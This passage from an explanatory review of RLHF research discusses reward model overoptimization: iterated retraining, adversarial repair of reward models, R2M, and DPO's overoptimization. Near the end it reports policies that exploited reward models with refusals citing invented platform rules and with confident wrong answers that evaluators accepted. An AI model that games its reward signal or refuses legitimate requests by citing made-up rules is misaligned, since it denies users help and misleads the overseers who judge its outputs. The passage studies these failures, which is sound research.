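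Policies that continued from the end of the previous round fit that assumption better, but they performed much worse. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model, with the reward models' data combined in the same way, improved every round. The researchers also tried starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights. Average performance then improved steadily, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

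This supports Gleave's claim that correcting the reward model may not correct the policy, though the mechanism seems to be different. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that long training had made the policy's responses less varied and so left later rounds less to select from. They found no sign that the policy had learned to hide its exploits, though they were not looking for this. The resulting policy was poor but not obviously dangerous, as Greenblatt had expected. Each round also ran far past the point where quality peaked, so stopping earlier might have avoided much of the damage.

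Gleave had suggested a similar remedy in 2023. Developers would train a policy, use human feedback on its responses to correct the reward model, return the policy to its last checkpoint, and train it again. The policy would never build on behaviour that training had rewarded by mistake. He expected this to need many more labels than ordinary RLHF. Wolf and colleagues' most robust method resets the policy to the original model instead, so every round also has to repeat the useful training. They note that this limits how far the policy can improve.

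Throwing away old reward models may also be wasteful. With the larger reward models, the researchers rewarded the policy with either the average or the lowest score from the reward models of all rounds so far. By the fourth round, both methods performed almost as well as the best method.

### Retraining without new human labels

Bukharin and colleagues used their deliberate attack to repair reward models before any policy had exploited them. They paired about 1,000 of the attacker's responses with ordinary responses that had scored above average on the same prompts. They labelled the ordinary response as better in every pair, without asking anyone to compare the two, because their attack almost always produced bad responses. They then added these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again.

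After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Ordinary RLHF against the repaired reward models could run two to three times as long before the policy became worse than the model it started from. This supports Greenblatt's position, since a small number of examples with no human labels made the reward model considerably more robust. The outcome is also better than KataGo's, where attackers still succeeded after nine rounds.

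But the comparison with KataGo is not quite fair. The attack searches for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it may have failed because both models shared the remaining errors. The repaired reward models delayed overoptimization but did not end it, and the best policies trained on them were only slightly better than before. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policies worse, probably because the attacker's responses were too similar. The whole procedure used computation in place of labels, taking 672 GPU-hours compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

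*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2M, which updates part of the reward model after every training step. R2M also gives the reward model the policy's internal activity, which the researchers found to be related to human preferences. To save computation, they update only the new layers that process this activity and the layer that produces the score.

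The table compares R2M with a frozen reward model and with a simpler method that updates only the scoring layer. The figures are win rates against reference answers.

| Reward model | Dialogue, Llama 3 policy (8B) | Dialogue, Qwen2.5 policy (3B) | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 30.2% | 26.0% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated | 31.8% | 27.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 31.2% | 81.6% |

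R2M uses no new labels, so this is weaker support for frequent updates than it first appears. In each group of responses to a prompt, R2M treats the one that the reward model scored highest as the winner and the one scored lowest as the loser. If the highest-scoring response is an exploit, the update teaches the reward model to prefer the exploit even more. Greenblatt's argument relies on people correcting such mistakes, and R2M has no step in which they do.

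The benefit seems to come mainly from the policy's internal activity. When Huang and colleagues replaced that activity with random noise, the Llama policy's win rate fell to 26.4%, below the result with a frozen reward model. Updating the scoring layer alone helped only slightly in dialogue and hurt in summarization. The paper reports that R2M raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. But the researchers did not track a gold score to the point of collapse, so their results are weak evidence about how long such a reward model would withstand exploitation.

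### Training without a reward model

Greenblatt also pointed out that developers may not need a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on people's comparisons. He thought DPO should remove the robustness problem in ordinary RLHF.

DPO starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, for which r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the term with Z and leaves

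P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp( β ln(π(B)/π₀(B)) − β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) )).

Training adjusts the policy to maximize the probability that this formula gives to the choices people made. There is no separate network to exploit, but the policy itself now acts as a reward model, because the formula uses β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the score of a response y. The comparisons constrain that score only for the responses that people saw.

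Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 10% each. People usually prefer A. The two policies below fit this preference equally well.

| | Reference model | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 10% | 17.6% | 2% |
| Response B | 10% | 2.4% | 0.27% |
| All other responses | 80% | 80% | 97.7% |
| Predicted chance that people prefer A | – | 88% | 88% |

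The first policy has moved probability from B to A, while the second has made both rare and moved the probability to responses that nobody compared, which may be good or bad. Training on the comparison does not favor the first policy over the second.

Gleave guessed in 2023 that DPO would hide the problem without removing it, and suggested testing this by repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They found that DPO and two related methods also overoptimize. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, often before training had completed one pass through the data. This counts against Greenblatt's suggestion but not against his main argument. If developers collect new comparisons as the policy changes, a bad response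 that has become common will appear among them, whether or not there is a separate reward model.

### When the labels are wrong

The experiments on repeated RLHF leave out Gleave's objection about judgment. Wolf and colleagues' gold model defines what counts as good, so its scores cannot be wrong. Bukharin and colleagues could label their pairs automatically only because the attacker's responses were obviously bad.

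The reward model's error, as defined earlier, is e = (r − h) + (h − g), where r is the reward model's score, h is the human rating and g is true quality. Retraining on new labels reduces the first part by bringing the model's scores closer to human ratings, but it does not change the difference between those ratings and true quality.

Suppose that labellers compare an exploit with an honest answer and prefer the exploit with probability q. With enough such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model learns to score the exploit higher than the honest answer by

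ln( q / (1 − q) ).

If labellers choose the exploit 20% of the time, its reward ends up about 1.4 points below the alternative's, and training discourages the policy from using it. At 60%, its reward ends up 0.4 points above the alternative's. Collecting more labels then only makes the reward model fit the labellers' mistaken preference more closely, and Greenblatt's third step fails however often developers retrain.

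Liu and colleagues found refusals that cited invented platform rules. Their gold judge scored these refusals highly, so a new judge trained on its labels would probably have learned to prefer them too. People would probably have caught that exploit at once. They are worse at catching confident wrong answers, which Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more often after RLHF than before. Greenblatt was right that people's failure to spot wrong answers is a different problem from a fragile reward model, but retraining makes it more important, because as new labels remove the exploits people can recognize, a growing share of those left are ones people miss.
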